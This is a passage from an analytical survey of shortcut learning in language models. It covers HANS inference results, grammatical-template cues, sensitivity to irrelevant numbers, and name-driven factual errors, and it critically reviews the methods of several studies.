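The best of the four models tested, all trained on MultiNLI, was BERT, which scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so chance is 50%.

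Scores this far below chance are more informative than scores near it. A model that couldn't parse the sentences would presumably guess and be right about half the time. BERT was wrong nearly every time, in the direction the rules predict. For example, it always predicted that a sentence such as "The senators mentioned the artist" entails the same sentence with the nouns swapped, "The artist mentioned the senators". It did better on some templates, and was right on half of the pairs in which the hypothesis repeated a clause following a word such as "unless".

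Other research had found that BERT does well on tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think BERT had the grammatical information it needed but did not use it for inference because training on MultiNLI had not taught it how.

HANS is also hard for crowd workers, who scored 76%, while linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), so the three rules probably don't explain their mistakes.

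When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates to the training data, BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS. To check whether it had simply memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT then handled some of the missing sentence types perfectly, including the swapped subjects and objects. But it got worse at some passive sentences. Before the extra training, it had always recognised that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". When the added passive sentences were all examples of non-entailment, its score on such pairs fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned another shortcut, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

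### Later models on the same sentences

The BERT result is now mainly of historical interest. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models from the GPT-4 generation, and later two versions of LLaMA 3, on 3,000 HANS pairs per rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the pairs where the rule is wrong. The first number is for direct answers and the second is for answers after written reasoning.

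| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8 / 77.3 | 58.3 / 59.3 | 40.2 / 35.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7 / 94.6 | 48.6 / 56.3 | 47.2 / 58.9 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 73.5 / 61.3 | 80.0 / 94.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 40.7 / 69.7 | 53.8 / 44.7 | 34.9 / 25.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 96.8 / 99.1 | 39.9 / 58.2 | 11.1 / 71.6 |

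The lexical-overlap rule no longer misled the best models, and GPT-4 got every lexical-overlap pair right. The subsequence and constituent rules still caused errors, and LLaMA 3 did worse than BERT on constituents when it answered directly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Their results support this for LLaMA 3, but GPT-4 scored 12 points lower on subsequences when it reasoned first, and GPT-3.5 barely improved.

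BERT's scores aren't directly comparable with those of the newer models, because BERT had trained on MultiNLI, where the rules work, while the newer models only received a prompt. When Yuan and colleagues put three solved MultiNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's score dropped from 83.8% to 38.7% on the lexical-overlap pairs and from 40.2% to 9.3% on the constituent pairs. LLaMA2-Chat-70B dropped below 4% for all three rules. GPT-4 was hardly affected on lexical overlap or subsequences, and it improved on constituents. Some of the progress since BERT may therefore come from not training on MultiNLI. HANS has also been public since 2019, so it may be in the newer models' training data.

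A low score on the "non-entailment" half of HANS doesn't prove that a model uses one of the rules. With three examples in its prompt, ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, scored 100% on the pairs with the answer "entailment" and 0% on the others. But it scored only 35.6% on ordinary MultiNLI items, where chance is about 33%, so it was probably answering "entailment" to nearly everything, whether or not the sentences shared any words. A preference for "neutral" inflates the score on the "non-entailment" half, because HANS counts "neutral" as "non-entailment". Mistral-7B got 96.2% of the misleading lexical-overlap pairs right, but only 53.9% of the ones where the rule works.

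Yuan and colleagues also claim that larger models use shortcuts more. Their LLaMA 2 results support this when the prompt contains examples. On the misleading subsequence pairs, for instance, the score falls from 59.5% for the smallest model to 12.4% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest. Without examples, the largest model does better than the other two on both subsequences and constituents, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

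Another of their tests uses the association between negation and contradiction, a cue that the audits of SNLI had found. They added a true statement such as "and green is not red" to the end of each MultiNLI hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often, as one would expect if it associated "not" with that label. A reader who was only being cautious, because the premise says nothing about colours, might have answered "neutral" instead.

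When asked how confident they were, the models rarely reported less than 60%. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy was wider on the challenge sets than on ordinary items, so their confidence gave little warning that a shortcut had failed.

The models' written reasoning is closer to an untruthful output than a wrong label is. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis, in which the professor does the recommending, "simply restates the same idea". This is a faithfulness hallucination because it misstates the text the model was given. It is not a false claim about the world, since the manager and professor are invented. It is also uncertain whether the statement explains the model's answer.

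*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests newer models than Yuan and colleagues did. It deletes the nouns or the verbs from inference items and measures how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains. On MultiNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of that accuracy without nouns and 64% without verbs. Mistral Large 3 kept 36% and 50%, and Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, kept 43% and 60%.

These figures are weaker evidence of a shortcut than a low score on HANS, because the remaining words may be enough to answer the question without one. "The man is juggling" and "The man is sleeping" still contradict each other without the word "man". Deleting words removes part of the intended signal, whereas HANS keeps all of it and uses examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer.

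### Grammar as a cue

In HANS, the cue is the overlap between two sentences. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies a cue within a single question, its grammatical template. A template is the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. If a model's training data contain many geography questions of this form, the model might learn to treat the form as a sign of geography, whatever the words mean.

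To separate grammar from meaning, Shaib and colleagues write each prompt in five variants:

- exact, with the wording from the training data: "Where is Paris located?"
- synonym, with the same grammar and meaning: "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- antonym, with the same grammar and a broken or reversed meaning: "Where is Paris undefined?"
- disfluent, with the same grammar and random words: "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
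- paraphrase, with the same meaning and different grammar: "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

In one example, the model answers "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The question is meaningless, so the model can't be responding to its meaning. It may be responding to the grammar, or it may answer "France" only because that is the word it associates most strongly with "Paris".

One test compares prompts whose grammatical template belongs to the subject being tested (in-domain) with prompts whose template belongs to another subject (cross-domain). A model that had only memorised associations, such as the one between Paris and France, would do equally well on both. A model that relied on the grammar would do well in-domain, even when the words made no sense, and badly cross-domain.

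For their main experiment, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own grammatical template. For countries, one sentence was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply "France". The wording is deliberately vague because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed the subject. In the cross-domain test, the model might get Paris in the template for artistic genres, "evidently shares an established relationship with", and the expected answer was still "France". The table gives the share of correct answers in-domain and then cross-domain, for models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

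| Variant | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

On prompts with the exact wording, the models' scores fell by 41 to 54 points when the template came from another subject, and the largest model's score fell the most. When the template matched the subject, the models scored almost as well on prompts with antonyms as on those with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues take this as evidence that grammar can override meaning.

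The results on disfluent prompts, however, suggest that grammar alone was not enough to produce the answer. In-domain, nonsense with the right grammar worked at most 24% of the time, no better than nonsense with the wrong grammar. The trained models seem to have needed a reasonably fluent sentence as well as the familiar template, so the prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a poor illustration of what they did.

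The antonym result is also less striking than it sounds. In the only full set of country prompts in the paper, "have a fundamental association" becomes "lack a superficial detachment". Reversing both the verb and the noun largely preserves the original meaning, because something that lacks detachment is attached. A model that treats the two prompts alike is arguably responding to their meaning.

The cross-domain scores are also hard to interpret because the wording was so vague that the template was the main clue in the prompt to which fact about Paris the model should supply. A person who had learned from the same examples would also be puzzled to see Paris in the template for genres. The experiment shows that the models learned to use the template, but it's less clear that using it was a mistake.

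### The same test on GPT-4o

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same reliance in models they had not trained. They used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of tasks that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. One task is Sentiment140, in which the model classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

With synonym prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 in-domain and 0.36 cross-domain. Accuracy also fell from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.85 to 0.48 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both settings. With disfluent prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.50 both in-domain and cross-domain.

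"In-domain" has a different meaning in this test because Shaib and colleagues didn't know which templates each model had seen with which tweets, and inferred it from the model's answers. If a model classified a tweet correctly with a template's exact wording, they counted the template as in-domain for that tweet, and otherwise as cross-domain. But a model that misclassifies a tweet under one wording will probably do so again when synonyms replace a few words. Some drop in accuracy from in-domain to cross-domain templates would therefore appear even in a model that had never linked any grammar to any task.

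The paraphrases give some reason to suspect this. They don't use the template, so a model that had lost accuracy because of the template should regain it with a paraphrase. But OLMo-2 lost nearly as much accuracy with paraphrases (from 0.59 to 0.24) as with synonyms.

The GPT-4o result may also come from a small number of tweets. All four of its in-domain scores on this task match multiples of 1/16 after rounding, and all four cross-domain scores match multiples of 1/14. If the samples were 16 and 14 tweets, the score fell from 11 out of 16 (0.69) to 5 out of 14 (0.36), which could easily be chance.

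Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 "speculative" because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They can confirm this only for OLMo-2. They also didn't test reasoning models or models trained on written chains of reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about most of the leading systems of 2026.

They add that reliance on grammar can make models hallucinate, but describe their evidence as preliminary. It includes a table of seven completions by OLMo-2 that were right in-domain and wrong cross-domain. Given "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", the model answered "England". This counts as an error because the expected answer was "London", but the resulting sentence is true. In another case, the model continued "Ontario becomes existential pancakes during" with "the Ottawa River", producing a sentence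 that is neither true nor false. None of the seven is a clear falsehood about the world. A convincing case would be a sensible question that a model answers correctly in one grammatical form and falsely in another.

### Details that cannot matter

An irrelevant number in a calculation is another surface feature that a model should ignore. Earlier tests of this mostly used school mathematics. Adding irrelevant context to word problems lowers models' accuracy. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy also varies between versions of a problem with the same structure. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, object that such tests lack a formal proof that the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. If an added sentence subtly changes the problem, a different answer may be justified.

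The DECOY benchmark has 155 families of physics problems, with four versions of each problem that differ in a single detail. In one family, the model has to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2.0 kg object moving at 6.0 m/s. The prompt also gives the floor area of the laboratory, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². The answer is 36 J in all four versions, from *E* = ½*mv*². To prove that the floor area doesn't affect the answer, a computer algebra program checks that the solved equation contains no symbol for it.

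Mishra and colleagues measure the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, not just whether it gives that answer. They feed the correct answer to the model and add up the log-probabilities of its parts. A family's sensitivity is the largest drop from the first version to any of the other three:

*S* = max over *j* of [ln *p*(correct answer | first version) − ln *p*(correct answer | version *j*)]

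A model that ignored the floor area would have a sensitivity of zero. They call a family sensitive if *S* is at least 0.5, meaning the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more. They fixed this threshold in advance. The threshold matters because almost any edit to a prompt shifts the probabilities slightly, and *S* is the largest of three drops.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was sensitive on 70 of 140 families (50.0%). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, was sensitive on 32 of the same 140 families (22.9%). Both models were sensitive on only 25 families, so sensitivity depends on the model as well as the problem.

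Qwen gave the correct answer to the floor-area problem, 36.0 J, all four times. But the log probability of that answer fell by 1.03 between the smallest floor and the largest, which left its probability at a little over a third of its value for the smallest floor. The model relied on the floor area to some extent even though every statement it made was true, so a test that only checked the answers would have missed that.

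The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the correct answer. In one problem, the correct torque was 6.928 N·m, and the prompt mentioned an unrelated wrench in the next workshop. Changing that wrench's torque from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m lowered Qwen's log-probability for the correct answer by 10.03. In another, the correct force was 18 N, and the probability fell most when the temperature of a wall was 18 °C. The model seems to have reacted to the numeral, since a temperature can't be a force. This applies only to near matches, because the correlation between closeness and sensitivity across 100 families was 0.07.

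A large drop in an answer's probability doesn't necessarily change what a model outputs. In the torque problem, Qwen's probability for the exact string "6.928 N*m" was already about 10⁻²⁰ in the first version, perhaps partly because the model writes the unit as "N.m". At that level, a further fall by a factor of more than 20,000 makes no practical difference to the output.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to find the parts of Qwen responsible for the effect. They disabled four attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, in the sixteenth of the model's 28 layers. They did this on 20 strongly sensitive families in which the irrelevant number had the same unit as the answer. They measured the change in *S* divided by its original value, so 1.0 means the drop has disappeared. Disabling the heads gave 1.87 on average, against 0.02 for random disturbances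 of the same size. One of the four heads produced almost the whole effect. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed (70.0% before, 71.3% after), so the intervention had not simply damaged the model.

This is good evidence that the heads contribute to Qwen's sensitivity. But a value of 1.87 means the intervention overshot, and the model typically became more confident in the correct answer when the irrelevant number changed, rather than indifferent to it. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama or in a larger reasoning model, so the result may be specific to Qwen.

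The torque problem also shows that a model's confidence can change without its truthfulness changing. When Qwen answered freely, it gave 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8 N·m for the four versions. The irrelevant wrench evidently affected its answers, but all four were false. Llama answered 8 N·m every time, which was also false, although its confidence shifted enough for the family to count as sensitive. In the floor-area problem, all of Qwen's answers were true. Neither problem shows an irrelevant detail turning a true answer into a false one. Even if one did, the false answer would be about an imaginary wrench, which would not establish that the same thing happens with real people and places.

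## Wrong factual answers that follow names and word associations

Questions about real people have checkable answers, and a model that answers one wrongly makes a false statement. Researchers began testing language models on such questions in 2019. Much of the early work used LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a benchmark that turns facts from databases into fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". The format suits BERT, which learned to predict missing words during pretraining.

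### Guessing a language from a name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) tested BERT on the native languages of French-speaking actors. BERT correctly filled in "French" for Jean Marais, but it answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose name sounds Italian. It also answered "Albanian" for Orane Demazis, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane. Jean is a typical French name, so BERT may have known no more about Marais than about Ceccaldi.

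The researchers removed the questions with helpful names in two steps to find out how much of BERT's score came from names. The first filter deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The second filter removed questions about people when BERT associated part of their name with the answer. For Jean Marais, BERT completed the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and then the same sentence with "Marais". If "French" was among its top three answers either time, the filter removed the question about his native language. It removed 58% of the native-language questions.

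BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after the second. The second drop looks small because the score averages more than 40 question types, and that filter, for personal names, applied to only seven of them. For those seven, the average drop works out to roughly 13 points.

Poerner and colleagues built a variant of BERT that replaces the person's name with a vector (a list of numbers) computed from Wikipedia's text and links. The two filters together lowered this variant's score only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which suggests that the remaining questions are not simply harder.

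This is good evidence that names helped BERT reach true answers. It is weaker evidence about false ones, because the score doesn't show what the wrong answers were. The five actors are only examples, so they don't show how often BERT made this mistake.

The answers about one actor, Sylvia Lopez, amount to a small experiment. When the model was given the vector in place of the name, it answered "French" for all five actors. When it was given both the vector and the name, it answered "Spanish" for Lopez. Only her name had been added, so the name must have changed the answer from true to false.

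### A misleading word before the question

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) put an irrelevant word in front of questions. BERT completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". They used only questions that the larger version of BERT had answered correctly, and counted how many it got wrong once the word was added.

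| Added word | Example before "Munich is located in ___" | General facts | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | "Dinosaurs?" | 22.1% | 11.7% |
| Right answer to a similar question | "Somalia?" | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| Wrong answer that BERT already found likely | "Prussia?" | 59.9% | 99.5% |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia?" | 41.2% | 98.4% |

A random word lowered BERT's accuracy much less than a plausible wrong answer did, so the odd format wasn't the only cause of its errors. The effect also occurs in more natural sentences. For example, BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___" with "Antioch", when the expected answer was "Jerusalem".

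The birthplace results may reveal little about BERT's knowledge, even though they look the most dramatic. BERT did badly on birthplaces, and only 386 of the benchmark's 2,937 questions qualified for the test. One of the 386 was about Anatoly Alexine, who was born in Moscow. BERT gave "Moscow" a probability of about 30% and "Kiev" about 20%. Adding "Kiev?" in front raised "Kiev" to almost 100% and cut "Moscow" to about 0.2%. But Moscow is also what one might guess from the name Anatoly, so the added word may have replaced one guess with another rather than overriding knowledge.

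Kassner and Schütze also added "not" to the questions. BERT completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly" and gave the word a higher probability (about 74%) than it did in "Birds can ___" (about 61%). On the general facts, negating the sentence left BERT's first choice unchanged in 45% of cases. Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT mostly chose words that co-occur with the subject and ignored the negation.

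"Birds cannot fly" is false as a general statement, and the association between birds and flying plausibly produced it. However, BERT has to fill in the blank, so these results don't show how often a model that can output "I don't know", such as a chatbot, would produce the falsehood.

### Prompts that learn the most common answer

The wording of LAMA's questions may not bring out everything a model has stored, so several research groups used additional facts to search for better wording. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed one such method, OptiPrompt, which replaces the words around the subject's name with trained vectors. It raised BERT's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% with the hand-written questions to 48.6%.

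They then checked whether the prompts were retrieving facts from BERT or learning from the training examples by training prompts for a network with BERT's design but random weights, which can't have stored any facts. This network still got 60.1% of the native-language questions right.

Every one of those right answers was "French", the most common answer in the training examples, so they are poor evidence that the model was guessing from names, or of anything else. The wrong answers about Ceccaldi and Demazis are more informative, because a model that always answered "French" would have got both right.

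Zhong and colleagues tested what names contribute by training a naive Bayes classifier, which learns only which words in a subject's name go with which answers. It got 24.6% of LAMA's questions right, compared with 17.3% for always giving the most common answer. Much of the gain came from a few types of question. On manufacturers, the score rose from 8.9% to 62.0%, because names such as "BMW M Coupe" contain the answer. On membership of organisations, it rose from 2.2% to 59.6%, partly because the classifier learned to answer "FIFA" for any name containing "football".

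Names barely helped predict the city of birth. Training the whole random network on birthplaces gave 6.4% accuracy, and 6.0 points of that came from always naming the most common city. But the network had only about 800 training examples for each type of question. Pretraining exposes a model to far more names, so BERT could presumably have learned much more about them.

Trained prompts could also make BERT's answers worse. BERT answered "Wales" to the hand-written question about where Snowdon is located. The benchmark marked this true answer as wrong because the expected answer was a continent. With prompts from either OptiPrompt or an earlier method, BERT answered "Antarctica", which was the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents in the training examples.

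This example shows nearly every step from a cue to a false statement. The type of question predicted the answer in the training examples, the prompt learned this pattern, and BERT gave a false answer about a real mountain. But an OptiPrompt is a string of vectors rather than a sentence, so BERT's output was not literally an assertion that Snowdon is in Antarctica. Zhong and colleagues also caution that one can rarely tell which strategy produced a particular answer.

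A small change in ordinary wording could have a similar effect. When an automatic search changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", BERT answered "bishop" for 50.9% of the people, up from 9.5%. "Bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3% of them.

### Which words an answer depends on

These studies infer the cue from the answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, instead removed words from Wikipedia sentences and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting a missing fact. One sentence gave Columbus's dates of birth and death and called him an Italian explorer, and BERT had to supply the date of his death. They compared three groups of words:

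- words that determine the fact according to a database ("Columbus" and "died")
- words next to the blank ("died" and "was")
- words that co-occur most strongly with the missing date across Wikipedia ("Columbus" and "explorer")

Each prediction's score is the reciprocal of the right answer's rank. If removing two words moves the right answer from first place to fourth, the score drops from 1 to 0.25, so the effect of those words is 0.75. The score is zero if the right answer ranks outside the top 100.

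For the smaller version of BERT, removing nearby words had an average effect of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for co-occurring words, 0.16 for the words that determine the fact and 0.11 for random words. Li and colleagues conclude that such models capture facts ineffectively, because they depend more on nearby and co-occurring words than on the words that determine the fact.

I would put less weight on this ranking than they do.

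"Died" and "Columbus" each belong to two of the groups. Nearby words also provide grammatical cues. Without "died" next to the blank, BERT may not predict a date at all, and using the word for that purpose is not a shortcut. The gap between co-occurring words and those that determine the fact is only 0.02 for this model, though it is wider for others, such as RoBERTa (0.22 against 0.14 in the large version).

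The second, more useful result is that BERT and similar models did better on differently worded questions about a fact when they had depended on the words that determine it, and worse when they had depended on nearby words. Depending on co-occurring words made little difference. But both results concern how highly the models ranked the right answer, so neither shows that co-occurrence produced a particular false answer.

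### True conclusions that don't follow

Larger models can recall far more than BERT, which creates a different problem when they have to reason from a given text. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found two biases.

Attestation bias is a tendency to accept a conclusion because the training data seem to support it. The conclusion "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas". Researchers replaced such premises with random ones about the same people or things, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion no longer followed. They also tested separately whether each model labelled the conclusion true. When a model had done so, it was more likely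 to wrongly label the conclusion as following from the random premise, by a factor of 1.9 for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM.

Part of this could come from sentences that invite a "yes" to any question. Changing the names gives better evidence. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is still valid if India and rice are replaced with Helsinki and apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 55.3% with other well-known names and 66.5% with rare names. The logic was the same each time, so the model must have been using the names. McKenna and colleagues describe names as indices to what a model has memorised.

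The second bias is toward accepting inferences from a rarer phrase to a more common one. Such inferences are often correct, because specific terms tend to be rarer than general ones. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", for example, and "consists chiefly of" is the rarer phrase. But "outlived" is also rarer than "helped", and "X outlived Y" does not entail "X helped Y". With random premises and placeholders instead of names, the models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference when the premise used the rarer phrase.

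The attestation bias affected performance more than the word-frequency bias did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on items where relying on attestation would give the right answer and 10.8 on items where it would give the wrong one. The corresponding scores for word frequency were 53.5 and 43.2.

McKenna and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, although the conclusion about Bush is true. The model is wrong about whether the premise supports it. This faithfulness error can lead to a false statement when the text differs from what the model was trained on. For example, an employee might ask whether the company rulebook allows working from home. A model trained on many rulebooks with a clause allowing it may answer yes, even if this one has no such clause.

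Changing a name can also make a model answer wrongly when the passage it is given contains the answer. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao et al., 2021) tested this by changing the answer's name throughout the passage. A model that relied on the passage should have given the new name. BERT's accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 78.8% on SQuAD, but on TriviaQA it fell from 73.4% to 50.4% overall, and from 76.4% to 40.1% when the answer was a place.

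The difference probably comes from how the datasets were made. People marked the answers in SQuAD's passages, while TriviaQA matched passages to questions automatically by searching for the answer's name. Some of those passages don't contain enough evidence to answer the question. Training on them encourages a model to rely on what it has learned about names, and some test items can't be answered any other way. The 23-point drop therefore reflects the dataset as well as the model.

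### Elton John and The Lion King

Few of these studies could compare a false answer with the model's training data. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) could because it used OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is open.

In the researchers' main example, the prompt describes a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El". OLMo answered "Elton John", who was not born there. Elvis Crespo would have been a correct answer. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John more likely. Elton John composed songs for that film, and the researchers traced the association to Dolma. Not having watched a film is no reason to think that someone wrote its music, so OLMo was apparently responding to the title alone.

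Their measure of association, Ψ, is the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used for words and labels, extended to groups of words that need not be adjacent. Ψ is the logarithm of the factor by which a group of words in the input raises the probability of an output. If the groups act independently, the log-probability of an output is its base value plus the sum of its associations with each group of words in the input. The model gives a false answer when that answer's total is higher than the true answer's.

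Suppose "Moscow" and "Toronto" start out equally likely as Petrov's birthplace. The surname makes "Moscow" 20 times as likely (Ψ = 3.0), and a mention of a Toronto school makes "Toronto" 8 times as likely (Ψ = 2.1), so the model answers "Moscow". If the text also mentions a Canadian passport, which makes "Toronto" another 4 times as likely (Ψ = 1.4), the total Ψ for "Toronto" rises to 3.5, above the 3.0 for "Moscow", and the model answers correctly.

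Real phrases aren't independent. "Lion King" and "King" overlap, for example, so adding their associations would count some of the evidence twice. Sun and colleagues present this part of their work as an intuition, not a rigorous proof.

The framework is also very broad, covering spurious correlations, errors in the training data, misleading prompts and facts the model has barely seen. True answers depend on associations too, so a strong association behind a false answer isn't necessarily spurious. It is spurious only if the model should have ignored it, as with the film title.

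Their distinction between two kinds of error is more helpful. In the first, the false answer has a much stronger association than the true one, and the model is confidently wrong. In the second, neither answer has a strong association, and the model more or less guesses. Their example of the second kind is a question about a very rare fact, which GPT-4o got wrong. Only the first kind fits the claim that a spurious feature caused the error.

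To find the words responsible, they place parts of the prompt in many random contexts and check how often the same false answer returns. This is better evidence than a single prompt, because if a phrase produces the same error in many contexts, the surrounding words are unlikely to be the cause. They report that the phrases they identified are also associated with the false answers in the training corpus.

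### The origins of GPT-4o's wrong names

If models follow names, their wrong answers might favour names of certain origins. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) tested this on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, using the 1,041 questions whose answer is a person's name. They checked whether a model that can't recall a Japanese name, for instance, substitutes an English one.

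GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 33.6% of these questions right, compared with 38% to 40% on the whole benchmark. The researchers used their own classifier to sort the correct names and GPT-4o's wrong ones into 12 groups by origin, and the two distributions were largely the same. But GPT-4o's accuracy varied between the groups, and it was not highest for the English group, which was the largest.

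This is evidence against a strong general preference for English names. But the comparison uses totals, which can match even if every individual answer has the wrong origin. For example, if 50 of the right answers are Japanese names and 50 are English, a model that swapped the two origins every time would still give 50 of each. The classifier is also wrong about one name in five, which makes the comparison less reliable.

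The result doesn't contradict the surname example either. In that example, the question contains the name and the model has to supply a place, whereas in these SimpleQA questions the name is the answer. A model might guess a Japanese name because the question mentions a Japanese university. Its wrong answers would then be names of the right origin, and the distributions would match because the model was following a cue in the question.

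Ming and colleagues also tested how well models can guess a person's country from a name alone. GPT-5 identified the right country for 58.6% of names in a test with 99 countries, where random guessing would get about 1%. It got 79.1% when the countries were merged into 12 groups. The labels came from where academics worked, so some were probably wrong. Still, GPT-5 has clearly learned what surnames suggest about origin, which is the second step from a cue to a false statement. The test doesn't cover the third step, which is whether GPT-5 would guess from a name when asked for a fact, because the researchers had asked it to guess.

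Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another model they tested, declined to answer about 60% of the SimpleQA questions. A model can have the same associations as GPT-4o and still give fewer false answers if it declines to answer when it has only those associations to rely on.

### Why frequency is hard to interpret

Counting how often each wrong answer appears with the subject in the training data is an imperfect test of the link, because true answers also tend to appear with their subjects. Paris and France, for example, appear together partly because Paris is in France. McKenna and colleagues cite two studies in which models were better at recalling facts about people and things that appeared more often in the training data. But frequency can hurt performance on other tasks. GPT-3.5 recognised fewer valid inferences with common names than with rare ones.

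Another difficulty is that the true fact may be rare. Suppose a model knows the birthplaces of famous Petrovs and answers "Russia" for all the obscure ones. Its errors will all fit the surname, but it has to guess only because it never learned those people's birthplaces. The surname explains why it guesses "Russia" and not "Peru". Without the surname, it would probably be wrong more often, unless it declined to answer.

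The evidence that the surname caused the wrong answer would be stronger if it showed that the model had learned the right birthplace and the name overrode it. Showing this requires a question that the model answers correctly from what it has learned, and then a cue that makes it answer falsely. The test with misleading words has this form, but some of BERT's original answers may have been guesses. The Elton John example shows that an irrelevant sentence can make a false answer more likely in a later model, but not that OLMo had learned where Elvis Crespo was born.

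Researchers can compare questions whose true answers are equally common in the training data only if they can search that data, and few companies publish it. McKenna and colleagues had to estimate word frequencies from Google's counts of words in books, which they call a crude substitute. Even with an open corpus such as Dolma, researchers can't tell from how often two names appear together whether the text states a fact about them. Wang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by writing the biographies themselves, so they control both the surname correlation and the facts.

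## Experiments that plant a correlation during training

Wang and colleagues invented the biographies they used, so they could change the strength of the surname correlation while keeping everything else the same. Any change in the models' answers must then come from the correlation.

The researchers generated 20,000 fictional people with six attributes each: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Gracie Tessa Howell, for example, comes from Camden, New Jersey, studies biomedical engineering and works for UnitedHealth Group. The pretraining data described 10,000 of these people in 50 differently worded texts each. For fine-tuning, the researchers wrote 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 people from the pretraining data. They reserved the 10,000 people left out of pretraining for tests.

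A program assigned each surname a value, such as a city. It gave each person their surname's value with probability ρ, and otherwise drew one at random from all possible values. At ρ = 0, the surname carries no information about the person's value. At ρ = 0.9, the surname's value is correct for slightly more than 90% of people. Every biography is true in the invented world, so a model's false answers can't come from copying errors in the biographies.

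Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models (based on OpenAI's 2019 language model) with 11 million to 1.06 billion parameters. They repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model that had already had ordinary pretraining, by continuing its training on a mixture of web pages and biographies.

They then asked the models about people who weren't in the training data. As ρ rose, the answers matched the value assigned to the surname more often, both in the models trained from scratch and in SmolLM2. This is direct evidence that a correlation in the training data causes a model to base its answer on a name. Earlier studies of BERT had to infer this from the pattern of its answers.

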